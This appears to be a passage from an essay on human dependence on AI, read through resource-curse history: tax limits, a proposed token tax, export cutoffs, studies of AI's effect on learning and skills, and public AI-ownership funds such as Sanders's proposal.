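The societies in the earlier cases could all turn to other countries. Kuwait hires foreign engineers, Meiji Japan sent a silk expert to Gorizia, and Nauru found a new income by holding asylum seekers for Australia. If people everywhere let AI run things and forgot how to run them themselves, no other society could teach them again, take them in or show them what they were missing. This would make the AI case worse than any earlier one, and it is why Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of influence could be permanent.

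A world without outsiders has two advantages. No foreign government could cut off humanity's AI as the United States cut off HIV programmes. The world as a whole also could not develop Dutch disease, which requires foreign trade, although a country that exported a lot of AI services might.

Individual countries that import AI do have an outside, but their position is closer to that of an aid recipient than that of an oil state. The profits go abroad, while the taxes that local workers used to pay may disappear. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

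(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε is an elasticity that determines how much the taxable labour base shrinks. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of national income. If AI raises α to 0.9, the limit falls below 10%. A country that is home to the AI companies can tax their profits instead, but a country that buys AI from them has less to tax.

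Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a "token tax", a charge on the small units of text that AI companies bill for. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, not where the company has its servers. If consumers in Kenya spent $100 million a year on foreign AI services, a 10% tax would bring in $10 million. Business use would be exempt, which protects local firms but limits the revenue. Irwin and colleagues admit that they haven't worked out how to tax people who run models on their own machines, and that powerful countries might block the tax.

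Countries that import AI can also lose access to it. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* reports that the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The UAE's flagship data centre does not protect the country against this, because two American firms, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate it. Saudi Arabia won the right to import 18,000 advanced chips only after pledging to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States, according to Phenomenal World (2026).

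These countries still have choices that humanity as a whole would lack. They can buy from a rival supplier, run an open-weight model themselves or train their own engineers. But importing AI will be as safe for them as importing cars is for New Zealand only if several good suppliers exist and some local people understand the systems.

### AI can teach, or do the homework

Unlike oil, AI can teach people the skills it might otherwise replace. Experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on how people use it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those with only their books, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. Another group used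 a version that gave hints written with teachers' advice instead of answers. Compared with the book group, they did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't add any lasting skill.

The same can happen to adults. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they didn't finish the task significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. The experiment was small and came from Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result.

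The best results come from lessons designed around AI. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, describes a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in which teachers guided pupils as they used a chatbot. Pupils who got a place by lottery scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who did not on a test that included English and digital skills. That is a large gain for six weeks, but the other pupils had no extra lessons, so part of it may have come from the additional time with teachers.

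Skills that people already have may also fade. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, and a heavier workload could explain some of the decline.

AI is clearly more useful for learning than oil, but it may give people even less reason to learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill once they think a machine will soon have it. Meiji Japan trained its own engineers partly because foreign ones were so expensive. A government that can rent an AI engineer for very little doesn't have that reason to train people instead. Most of the experiments lasted only hours or weeks and involved students who still expected to need a job, so they can't show how hard people would study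 if they didn't expect to need one.

### Who built it, and who governs it?

Abundance produced by AI would be unearned for most people, but not for those who design the systems and make the chips, or for the many more who wrote the text that the systems learned from. The engineers have the kind of knowledge that made Norwegians partners in their own oil fields, which gives them an advantage over a state that only collects royalties. Only a few thousand people in a few countries have that advantage, and they would lose it if AI took over AI research as well.

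Who owns the source of the income also matters. In most countries, oil in the ground belongs to the state. AI belongs to companies, so a ruler can't simply collect the rent, and several rival firms may be harder for him to control than one state oil company. But if governments give a say to whoever pays the taxes, they would give it to those firms. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much governments come to rely on corporate taxes, which provided only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

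Most of the countries that lead in AI, apart from China, are democracies that had courts, parliaments and a free press before any AI money arrived. Norway had these before its oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that highly democratic countries escaped the political damage that oil discoveries did elsewhere. The outlook for the democracies that lead in AI is therefore better than it was for Equatorial Guinea.

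However, those institutions aren't as secure as they look. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) reports that by 2024 the level of democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to where it was in 1985. Norway is also only a partial test, because its people still work and their taxes still help pay for most of the budget. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states stay responsive because they need their citizens, Norway's oil never removed that need.

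### Giving the public a share

Norway's oil fund has encouraged similar proposals for AI. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens, alongside a tax on land. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-off 50% tax on the shares of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also payable in shares, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Greg Casar would rather tax AI and spend the money on health insurance and training for people who lose their jobs to it.

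Suppose the companies Sanders has in mind were worth $2 trillion. The fund would own $1 trillion of shares, and if it spent 3% of its value each year, as Norway's rule allows, it could pay each of about 340 million Americans $88 a year. If the companies became twenty times as valuable, the payment would be about $1,760, similar to Alaska's oil dividend. So the fund would replace wages only if AI companies grew enormously, though that is also when people would need it most.

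Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. Sanders's proposed fund would own half of each of a few American AI companies, so one bad year for AI could wipe out much of its value. The government would also earn less whenever it restrained these companies, which might make it reluctant to regulate them, much as Norway's American investments seem to have made Norway cautious towards the US government.

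Mandiner's *Gazdagság munka nélkül* (2026), a Hungarian opinion piece, argues that following Norway would take more than a basic income. It calls for broad ownership of capital, shares for employees, computing power that small firms can afford, and courts where people can challenge decisions. Ownership does seem safer than a payment. Kuwait can end a person's benefits by withdrawing her citizenship, but to take shares she owns outright, the government would at least have to break its own property laws.

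Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxes AI heavily to pay a basic income may fall behind others that don't. They prefer to develop AI that makes people more productive, so that people keep their economic power. That would preserve more agency than any payment, but it works only as long as a person with AI produces more than the AI would alone. After that, employers would need a subsidy or a quota to keep people on, and Saudi Arabia's experience with quotas suggests that many would be hired in name only.

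Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass new taxes early, while they still have a reason to care what voters think. This advice fits the history better than their description of Oman does. Norway's parliament settled its oil policy before much of the money arrived. The Cortes of Castile had to bargain after the king had already spent his money.
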